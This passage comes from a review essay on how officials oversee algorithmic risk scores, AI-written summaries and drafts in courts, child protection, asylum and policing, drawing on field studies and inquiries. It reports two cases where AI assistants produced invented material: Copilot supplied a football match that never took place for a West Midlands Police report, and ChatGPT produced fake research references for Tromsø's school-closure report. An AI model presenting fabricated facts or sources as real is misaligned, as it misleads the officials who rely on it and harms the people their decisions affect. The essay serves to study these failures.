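The effort of making a correction may explain part of the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. An office that requires a written explanation for every override could therefore make commission errors more common without changing the level of automation.

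### What carries over to case files

The routine benefit is the best-supported part of the trade-off outside the laboratory tasks of the meta-analysis. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool for a Los Angeles court. The court handles up to 30,000 requests a year from debt collectors for judgments against people they have sued, most of whom never respond. The tool checks whether a request meets each legal requirement and cites passages from the case file, which averages about 55 pages. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. The gains were largest on requirements that took the most searching through documents.

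The students had more time than court staff, who spend an average of four minutes on a case. Staff under that pressure might benefit more from the tool, or might check its citations less. The experiment also compared only one version of the tool with no tool, so it cannot show whether a version that only highlighted passages would have led to fewer uncorrected errors than one that also made recommendations.

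Evidence from judges is also hard to place on a scale of automation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, finds that risk assessment tools have at most a very modest effect and that judges do not appear to over-rely on them. That would fit the proposed boundary if a score leaves the choice of action to the judge, but it could equally mean that judges pay little attention to the tools. The high-quality studies cover only a few tools, almost all in the United States.

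Findings from cockpits and control rooms about the harm after a failure are harder to apply to government decisions, because failures in those settings usually become visible. An aircraft drifts off course or a pressure reading changes, and the crew learns within minutes that something is wrong. A benefits official who stops the wrong person's payment sees a completed case. The error may come to light only if the claimant objects, perhaps months later and to a different official. Pilots could therefore learn from experience to be more careful with a faulty tool, while officials might not.

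Officials often have fewer competing tasks than pilots, but this difference may matter less, because the number of simultaneous tasks did not seem to affect the trade-off in the meta-analysis. However, only four of the 18 experiments gave participants a single task, so this is only weak evidence that the results apply to offices.

The experiments are also far too short to capture slow loss of skill. Participants who take over when the automation fails have usually practised the manual task earlier that day. An official who has approved recommendations for five years may have forgotten how to work out a claimant's earnings from payslips, and one hired after the office bought the software may never have learned.

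## Officials advised by risk scores and recommendations

Officials may treat a scoring tool's advice differently than volunteers in an experiment do, because officials decide hundreds of cases, answer to managers and may see a mistake reported in the news. Researchers can observe officials at work in field studies, but they rarely know what an official would have decided without the advice. The most informative studies compare similar cases that received different advice because of a lottery, a change in the law or a software fault.

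These studies test whether people can oversee decisions made with algorithms, as many laws assume. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents and found that they let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decision, but rarely cite evidence that people can do this.

### Dane County's judge, with and without advice

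Much of the field evidence comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial on a signed promise to return or must first deposit money (cash bail). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signed promise.

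The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half or so. These percentages follow from their counts:

| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the advice | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Decision differed when the advice was cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Decision differed when the advice was release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
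| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the advice in about 75% of cases where the judge saw it and about 70% of cases where the judge did not, so the high match rate is not evidence of heavy reliance. Showing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, and left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged.

To find out whether the advice improved decisions, researchers need to know how defendants would have behaved if released on a signature. They cannot observe this for anyone the judge required to pay. Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 750 in each on a signature. Without the advice, 600 of those released stay out of trouble and 150 do not. With it, the numbers are 620 and 130.

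The advice has prevented 20 mistaken releases. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble. With the advice, 20 more of them were released, so 20 fewer faced cash bail unnecessarily. In all, the advice has prevented 40 errors, though the total number of errors is unknown.

In the real trial, the PSA's advice did not change the judge's error rate. Following the PSA in every case would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. By this measure, the judge's frequent departures from the PSA were not algorithm aversion, because following it more closely would have made decisions worse.

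An average effect near zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter with men rated as risky. The paper found no substantial effect on racial differences.

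### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent crimes, a score below a cut-off produces a recommendation to divert the offender from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

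Judges responded to the advice but diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended diverting. Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for offenders the policy covered with changes for those it did not. Incarceration for nonviolent crimes stayed about the same, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The 2024 journal version likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety.

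Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. If researchers measured only reoffending, the judges' leniency would look like poor prediction, but many judges may have understood the risk and thought a 19-year-old deserved less blame.

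Some overrides have a more practical cause. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews about the Virginia tool, found that use of the tool's results depended partly on whether the community had alternative programmes. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to jail may agree with the score but have nowhere else to send them.

The scores may also have given judges little information. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. They could still sort many defendants by risk, but it is unclear whether judges learned anything new from this.

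Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score. The difference in leniency resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested in their survey experiments, although defendants with equal scores can differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

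Average sentences for sex offences fell, even though Virginia designed the risk tool for those offences to permit longer sentences for high-risk offenders and did not authorise shorter ones for anyone else. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, since they could point to it if the case went wrong. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

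### Kentucky's recommendation as cover for the judge

A change in Kentucky law allowed a closer test of this idea. When police book someone into jail there, a court employee phones a judge within 24 hours to describe the defendant and the alleged crime, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. From March 2011, the employee used a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. The employee told the judge whether the defendant was low risk (up to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more), but not the score itself.

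In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone labeled low or moderate risk. The checklist and the labels stayed the same. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from this period. The recommendation to release defendants without money bail applied to 90% of cases, although judges had previously released only 32% of defendants this way. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share had been 31%. After the law took effect, it rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

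Albright also looked at cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, where both the label and the recommendation change. The labels existed before the law, so Albright could separate the two effects by comparing release rates before and after it. Before the law, the rate of release without money bail was 6.1 percentage points higher just below the cut-off than just above it. Afterwards the gap was 13.7 points, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 7.6 points, an increase of almost half from the 16% baseline. Some judges may not have heard the labels before the law required judges to consider them, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to 6.2 points. In the abstract of a November 2024 version of the paper, Albright puts the increase for these cases at 40%.

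If advice only improved judges' predictions, Albright argues, the new law should have changed nothing, because they already had the predictions. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost the judge. In a simplified model, a judge releases a defendant without money bail if

chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed for it < chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detention.

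Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and being blamed for it would cause the judge 10 units of trouble. The expected trouble from release is 2 units. Money bail has a 60% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which causes 2 units of trouble, so its expected trouble is 1.2 units and the judge sets money bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, blame might cause only 5 units of trouble. The expected trouble from release then falls to 1 unit, and the judge releases the defendant.

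The judge in this example believes throughout that the risk is 20%. The judge has not misread or overlooked any evidence, and complies for self-protection. Warning such a judge about automation bias would do nothing, because complying is a sensible response to an incentive.

The same incentive can make officials harsher. Albright describes a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed six people. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. In the benefits office, self-protection would lead to more wrongful stops, because an official who continues a payment that the software has flagged as fraudulent takes a personal risk, while one who wrongly stops it can cite the recommendation as a defense.

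Albright infers this motive from the judges' decisions, which also fit other explanations. The labels ranked defendants without giving probabilities, so judges may have learned from the law that "moderate" was meant to be low enough for release. They may instead have felt a duty to follow the legislature, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* presents a more general model in which a recommendation becomes a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, whatever the reason. The Kentucky results establish that recommendations can change decisions even when the underlying prediction stays the same.

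The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the law's initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that judges faced no oversight or penalty for ignoring the scores. Protection from blame was evidently not enough to keep judges following the advice.

The law also helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same scores. Megan Stevenson, who studied the reform before Albright did, told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Albright attributes the gap mainly to differences between judges, since those who served populations with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Such a gap can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, so a statewide difference in overrides does not by itself show selective adherence by individual judges.

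### Which overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve on a tool when they override it. It covers bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain, or 18% overall. The advice still influenced them, as release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

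A judge might override the tool because they predict misconduct differently or because they want to release more people. To isolate the effect of prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. If only 13 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides have made the releases riskier.

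As in Dane County, nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the outcomes of lenient judges' cases to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The findings depend on these estimates. If the researchers had not used the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

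They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. Almost 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the less successful ones, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Their advantage seems to have come from information the tool did not have. In a survey, the successful judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.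 They were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups did not differ much in experience or political affiliation.

The tool did worse than the judge in Dane County but better than most judges in this city. The studies' measures differ enough to explain at least part of the gap. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations unchanged, and the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Angelova and colleagues set the tool to be exactly as lenient as each judge. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them, in which case a court could gain by keeping the scores and changing the cut-off.

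Researchers would learn more by recording what judges knew. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA, in which the researchers could see all the information available to the judge, including the written statements police submit to justify an arrest.

### Wrong scores in child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study whether officials notice when a tool malfunctions, which none of these court studies shows. Workers there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

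For a time, the risk-scoring tool used by child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calculated some scores from incorrect data because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so it had clearly influenced them.

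This comparison of how officials responded to right and wrong advice is stronger evidence against automation bias than any overall override rate. But the workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which would often have pointed towards the correct score. Most of the errors were also small. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not it misjudged the danger to a child.

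Workers can show useful judgement by following wrong recommendations less often than correct ones, yet still fail to catch most of the errors. This would happen if they followed 80% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones.

Judges in Maryland received some incorrect sentencing recommendations because people had miscalculated them. According to Albright, recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that, for violent crimes, judges were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones.

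*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises later research on Allegheny County, which found that following the tool would have produced racially biased decisions and that workers reduced this bias by overriding the tool. The county had told workers little about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable and made a game of working out together how it behaved. They could apparently correct some of its decisions without understanding the model, perhaps because they had information about the families that the model lacked.

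These studies compare decisions with a score or with other decisions, but an agency ultimately wants to know whether children are safer. Grimon and Mills tested this in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial that gave child protection workers an algorithm's risk score for only some cases. Children were injured less often when workers had access to the score. How often workers agreed with the algorithm would have been a poor measure of safety, because workers can use a score to decide which cases to discuss more carefully and still reject what it implies.

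### Job centres and the police

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. A computer assigned the profile from an interview, and the clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred profiles. Clerks had little time for each case, some feared having to justify a change to a supervisor, and some thought the computer was more objective.

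*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a randomised trial in which Swiss caseworkers, unlike the Polish clerks, largely ignored a tool's advice. The software predicted how each training or employment programme would affect a jobseeker's prospects and suggested the best one. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received these predictions, but they had full discretion and no particular reason to comply. The Polish clerks worked with a profile already filled in, and changing it took effort and could attract attention. The two tools differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that the procedure around a tool can matter at least as much as officials' attitude to machines.

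Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. The estimate helps determine what protection the police provide. In an external audit, the organisation Eticas (2022) reported that officers kept VioGén's rating in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the 95% would include any officers who thought a rating was too high. It would also include any who missed a victim's danger because the rating was low, a more serious error because it could lead to the victim's death.

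Catalan prison officials also rarely disagree with RisCanvi. This is more surprising than the low rate of disagreement among VioGén's users, because prisoners stay in custody long enough for staff to get to know them. But the low rate could also mean that staff enter information that already reflects their opinion of the prisoner, which would make the tool's score more likely to match their judgement.

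Some errors in police use of facial recognition are known, but the error rate is not. The software compares a face from a camera with a database and returns possible matches, which detectives are supposed to treat as leads. In *Arrested by AI*, The Washington Post (2025) found that 15 American police departments had arrested people identified this way without independent evidence linking them to the crime. At least eight people in the United States were known to have been wrongly arrested after a match. Basic police work, such as checking an alibi, could have cleared many of them.

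These cases fit the definition of automation bias where detectives could easily have checked the match and did not. They do not show how common the bias is, because nobody has counted the matches that detectives investigated and rejected. A second check can also fail to be independent, because a lookalike chosen by software is likely to fool a person comparing the same pictures. In Detroit, after software matched a shoplifter's image to Robert Williams, a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked Williams out of a set of photographs.

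### What an override rate can show

Accurate and random overrides can produce the same override rate, so Poland's rate of under 1% doesn't prove that clerks stopped thinking, and the 30% in Dane County isn't necessarily a sign of healthy independence. Suppose a benefits office's software makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and officials override ten. The override rate is 1% whichever ten they choose. If they override exactly the wrong ones, the review is perfect. If they override ten at random, they will probably catch none of the errors and will add about ten of their own.

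Even when officials override a tool much less often than it errs, bias may not be the cause. They may lack the evidence that would expose the errors, or they may notice the errors and approve the recommendations anyway. In Allegheny County, overriding the highest scores requires a supervisor's approval. An agency can also discourage overrides informally, for example by asking officials to explain each one at a team meeting. The records would then show that officials agreed with the tool, even if they might express doubts in an interview.

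The records may also leave out what happened before a case reached the judge. Riley, who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight American jurisdictions, points out that the officers who prepare risk assessments can override them too. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, these officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. A judge who agrees with such an officer is overriding the algorithm on another official's advice.

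High override rates are just as ambiguous. Most judges in that city made releases riskier by overriding the tool, and the judges who improved on it did not override it more often. An agency that set a target for overrides could not have told the two groups apart and might have encouraged more harmful overrides.

Interviews show how officials believe they use the advice, which the rates don't measure. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed public employees who worked with algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common approach, and full deference was rare. How people used a tool seemed to depend on whether they understood it, saw value in it and could suggest changes to it, whether its output matched their expectations, and how they viewed human judgement.

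An official who reads every file and considers the score might still agree with the tool 95% of the time. But people are not always aware of what influences them. The hiring and lending professionals in the European Commission's experiment could not reliably say how much they relied on AI. Similarly, an official whose estimate has shifted towards a score may sincerely call it their own judgement. Few people would tell an interviewer that they approve whatever the computer proposes. Snow's interviews are therefore good evidence that officials do not see themselves as rubber stamps, but weaker evidence of how many errors they let through.

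To learn whether officials follow a tool's advice when they should, an agency could withhold the advice in a random sample of cases, as the Dane County trial did, and see how often officials make the decision the tool recommends without seeing its advice. It would then need to investigate some of the cases fully, including ones where officials agreed with the tool, to find out which recommendations were wrong. Without that investigation, the agency would know only how much the advice changes decisions.

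## Officials working from AI-written summaries and drafts

The judges and caseworkers in these field studies received a score or a short recommendation and had to learn the facts of the case from another source. A large language model can also supply the facts, by condensing a long file into a page or answering questions about it, and it can draft a decision for an official to sign.

### What a summary leaves out

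Suppose the claimant's file in the benefits office is 60 pages long. A risk score of 82 contains no facts, so an official who wants to know the reasons for it has to open the file, and may find the employer's letter there. An official given a summary might instead read that tax records show wages from March to August that the claimant did not report. That may be true, but if the model left out the employer's letter, the official can discover the omission only by reading the file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

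References to the file help officials catch false statements, because they can compare the statement with the cited page. References are much less useful for catching omissions, because the model can't attach one to a fact it left out.

The error rate is also harder to measure for summaries than for risk scores. An agency can compare thousands of scores with what happened later, but someone checking a summary has to read the whole file and judge whether anything left out matters. The quality of the writing is a poor guide to accuracy, because a model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

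### Asylum summaries at the Home Office

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, piloted two language-model tools in 2024. One summarised applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searched and summarised the department's policy notes on applicants' home countries.

According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. This 32% saving implies that the average review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Officials logged the information on each case themselves.

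Technical specialists read every summary before the officials did and judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete. They removed these summaries, and officials handled those cases in the usual way, so the pilot could not test whether officials would have noticed the faults. The 23-minute figure also excludes the time the specialists spent checking.

In the evaluation, a similar share of decisions passed a quality check with and without summaries. This is weak evidence that the tool is safe, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty. Even if those summaries had been left in, a small sample of decisions might not have revealed the harm. Suppose officials decide 1,000 cases and 90 of the summaries are faulty. If 30 of the faults could change the outcome and officials catch half of those, 15 decisions will be wrong. A reviewer who samples 100 decisions should expect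 to find one or two of the 15, too few to stand out from ordinary mistakes. Over the same 1,000 cases, the summaries would save the department about 383 hours.

None of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. The evaluation says the summaries could not have, because they do not replace any stage of the process. But officials spent about a third less time reviewing transcripts, so the summaries probably replaced some of their reading.

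The evaluation relies on a survey that only 26 people answered. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said they saved little time because the references were missing, which suggests that they were trying to check the summaries.

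Officials described the summary as a refresher. Only someone who already knows the transcript has a chance of noticing that the summary leaves something out. The department could compare officials who know the transcript with officials who first learn of the case from the summary, by giving both groups the discarded summaries in an exercise on closed cases and counting the faults they catch.

In April 2026, a member of parliament asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. In his written answer, *Asylum*, the minister relied on the principle of the "human in the loop" and said that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim (Norris, 2026). This leaves the decision with an official but gives them no way to recognise a faulty summary. According to another ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*), the tool was not yet in operational use.

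Applicants might be the best people to spot an omission, because they know what they said in the interview. But SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that the department does not tell them when it uses these tools in their cases.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended banning supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. A safety advisory group convened by the city council received this advice and backed the ban on 16 October. After public criticism, it arranged to meet again on 24 October and asked the police to set out their evidence in writing.

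A police report stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, reports that someone at the force attributed the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The person who ran the search had the first chance to catch the error. Gizmodo reports that West Ham played the Greek team Olympiacos that day, so checking a fixture list would have exposed it. Repeating the search might not have helped, because Microsoft said it could not reproduce the false result.

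The force's intelligence staff should have provided the second check. But Cooke found that some material in the report had bypassed them, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped prepare it. Senior officers approved the report anyway, possibly without knowing that Copilot was involved. The parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the chief constable did not initially know about it. The chief constable twice gave the committee a wrong explanation of where the match had come from, then corrected it in a letter in January 2026.

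The advisory group was the last check on the evidence before it could affect the group's advice. The committee concluded that the group had not challenged the police enough, although much of what the police described was on the public record. The group may have assumed that the police had verified their evidence, but the police had skipped that step.

The invented match first appeared in the report for the second meeting, so it did not cause the original ban, but other output from Copilot may have contributed to it. The police case relied heavily on disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax. The committee found that some of the police's key claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, and that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, included information from an AI search.

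But people introduced errors too. The police reported that 5,000 officers had been on duty in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The police also wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, the only person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown into a canal by a pro-Palestinian group. Official Dutch reports, which the force had already assessed, confirmed this.

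Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced the police's assessment. The police had come to see the supporters as unusually dangerous, and they did not challenge false claims that fitted this view, whether the claims came from Copilot or from officers. This resembles selective adherence, though we cannot know whether the police would have checked a Copilot result that made the supporters look harmless.

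The force suspended its use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). This removes one source of invented facts, but an unverified claim from social media could still bypass the intelligence staff in the same way.

### Invented research in Tromsø

On 18 February 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø published a plan to close eight schools, along with a background report that cited research on school size and quality. The municipality commissioned PwC to evaluate its use of AI, and *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) lists seven invented references in the background report.

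PwC traces them to the order in which the staff worked. They used ChatGPT to summarise an existing text about school sizes, then asked it for sources. It produced references with authors, dates and publishers, which made the text look as if it were based on research. Even real references would not have been the basis for what the staff had written.

Several safeguards could have caught the problem:

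| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A policy from September 2024 told staff never to trust AI text without checking it | The municipality posted it on the intranet but gave no training |
| A comment in the working document asked whether AI had generated the sources | Nobody had overall responsibility for quality, and nobody followed the question up properly |
| The working group began checking the reference list | It did not finish, and its deadline had moved forward by two days |
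| Senior managers received the documents before publication | They received them on a Friday for a presentation the following Monday, and read them too generally to catch false references |

University staff found the errors on 27 March, more than five weeks after publication, when they looked up the references while preparing a response to the consultation.

The comment in the working document shows that at least one person suspected the truth. Better training in automation bias would have done little to help that person, who needed somebody with the time and responsibility to act on the question. The project leader, by contrast, told ChatGPT not to quality-check the text and sources, according to chat logs described in *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), an account by journalists at the newspaper iTromsø. The newspaper obtained several hundred pages of these logs after months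 of appeals.

The two accounts differ on how much of the report ChatGPT wrote. PwC describes its use in one chapter, whereas Giske and colleagues write in one place that the municipality used ChatGPT to generate the whole report and in another that it generated part.

PwC also concludes that the invented sources did not affect the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That decision doesn't explain why the plan closed these eight schools in particular, and PwC found that the plan did not explain how its authors had weighed the council's principles. The municipality withdrew the report, and its chief executive and education director had to step down.

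The West Ham match and the Norwegian references were both invented, and outsiders can expose inventions by looking them up. That check doesn't reveal what a summary left out, so omissions may be much more common than the known scandals suggest.

### Accepting and editing a model's text

Officials who receive a draft usually have to approve or edit it, and editing may not be a reliable safeguard, because writing with a model can change what the writer thinks. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote with help from a chatbot. Both the opinions in their texts and the opinions they held themselves moved towards those the chatbot suggested. If officials respond the same way, one who edits a draft refusal might become more convinced that refusal is right without having seen any new evidence.

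The effort needed to make a correction also matters, as it did in the data-labelling experiment. An official can fix a clumsy sentence in a draft decision in seconds, but reversing the conclusion may mean rewriting every paragraph that supports it. Labelling data is much simpler than deciding a case, so the effect on officials could be much larger or smaller.

An agency can't use the number of edits to judge how carefully officials review drafts. Suppose an official rewrites 40% of a letter that stops a payment, improving the tone and correcting a date, but never opens the claimant's file. From the edit log, the review would look careful, even though the official hadn't checked whether the payment should stop.

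Officials who rely on drafts for a long time could also lose the skill needed to check them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began using it. The figure may differ for reading case files, but the study shows that skills can decline within months.

### When a summary becomes a recommendation

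A summary belongs mainly to the second stage of automation, analysing information. It also affects the first stage, gathering information, because it determines which parts of the file reach an official who reads nothing else. A draft decision belongs to the third stage, choosing an action. The same model can move between these stages by changing a few words:

| What the model writes about the claimant | Stage |
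|---|---|
| "Pages 12 and 31 mention wages." | Gathering information |
| "Tax records show wages from March to August that the claimant did not report." | Analysing it |
| "The claimant concealed earnings from March to August." | Analysing it, but with a finding that may settle the decision |
| "We are stopping your payment because you concealed earnings." | Choosing an action |

A legal opinion on the Home Office's tools, reported by the immigration law website EIN, stresses that both tools create new text for the official to consider and do more than index or organise existing material. By that description, they analyse information, even though they do not recommend granting or refusing asylum.

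A summary in effect becomes a recommendation when it leaves the official with only one reasonable decision, although someone who had read the whole file would see others. Whether this has happened depends on the contents of the file as well as the wording of the summary. The second sentence in the table is neutral if nothing in the file explains the wages, but it favours stopping the payment if the model has left out the employer's letter. An asylum summary might accurately report that an applicant gave two dates for an arrest but omit the applicant's explanation ten pages later, leaving the official with only a reason to doubt the applicant.

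A full draft supplies reasons for stopping the payment as well as the recommendation to stop it. An official who has to write those reasons may discover that the evidence does not support them. With a draft, the official can send the claimant a well-argued letter without having worked out the argument or checked it against the file.

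## Decisions that take effect unless stopped, or without review

An official has to sign a draft decision before it takes effect, but at level three and above, the software's decisions take effect without a signature. For example, a payment may stop on Friday night unless an official cancels the stop, or it may stop without any official knowing. Officials have less influence on individual cases at these levels, but people still choose the rule the software applies, decide which data to trust, answer complaints and hear appeals.

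### When doing nothing approves

Van Rooy expects omission bias at level three, where the software's choice stands unless someone acts. But omission bias can favour either outcome, depending on which happens by default.

Suppose an official believes that wrongly stopping a payment does 10 units of harm and wrongly continuing it does 4. An official who weighs both harms fully should continue the payment whenever the chance that the stop is wrong exceeds 4 ÷ (4 + 10), or 29%. Now suppose the official has omission bias and counts any harm that results from doing nothing at only a third of its real size:

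| | Harm the official discounts | Payment continues if the chance that the stop is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No omission bias | None | 29% |
| Level two: stop needs approval | Wrongly continuing | 12% |
| Level three: stop goes ahead unless vetoed | Wrongly stopping | 55% |

An official who thinks there is a 40% chance the stop is wrong will continue the payment at level two but let it stop at level three, even though the evidence, the software and the official's values are the same.

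These numbers are invented, and the real effect might be much smaller. If the official at level two has to press either "approve" or "reject", neither choice counts as doing nothing.

A veto also makes neglect harder to detect. At level two, the agency knows that somebody pressed a button. At level three, unless the agency logs which files officials read, a decision that an official studied for half an hour and accepted leaves the same record as one that nobody opened.

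### The out-of-the-loop problem

Officials who stop deciding cases may also lose the knowledge and skill they need to intervene. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants made navigation decisions with a simulated expert system that did varying amounts of the work. When the system failed and they had to decide alone, those who had understood the situation less well took longer. Participants understood the situation less well under full automation than at intermediate levels. They still noticed the basic facts but were worse at grasping what those facts meant, which Endsley and Kiris attributed mainly to the shift from working on the problem to watching the system's solution.

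A benefits official who finds a notice on Monday morning might likewise see the claimant's wages and the stopped payment but not understand why the software connected them. A few seconds' delay would matter much less in this work than a gradual loss of skill, which short experiments cannot measure.

### Robodebt and the yearly income divided by 26

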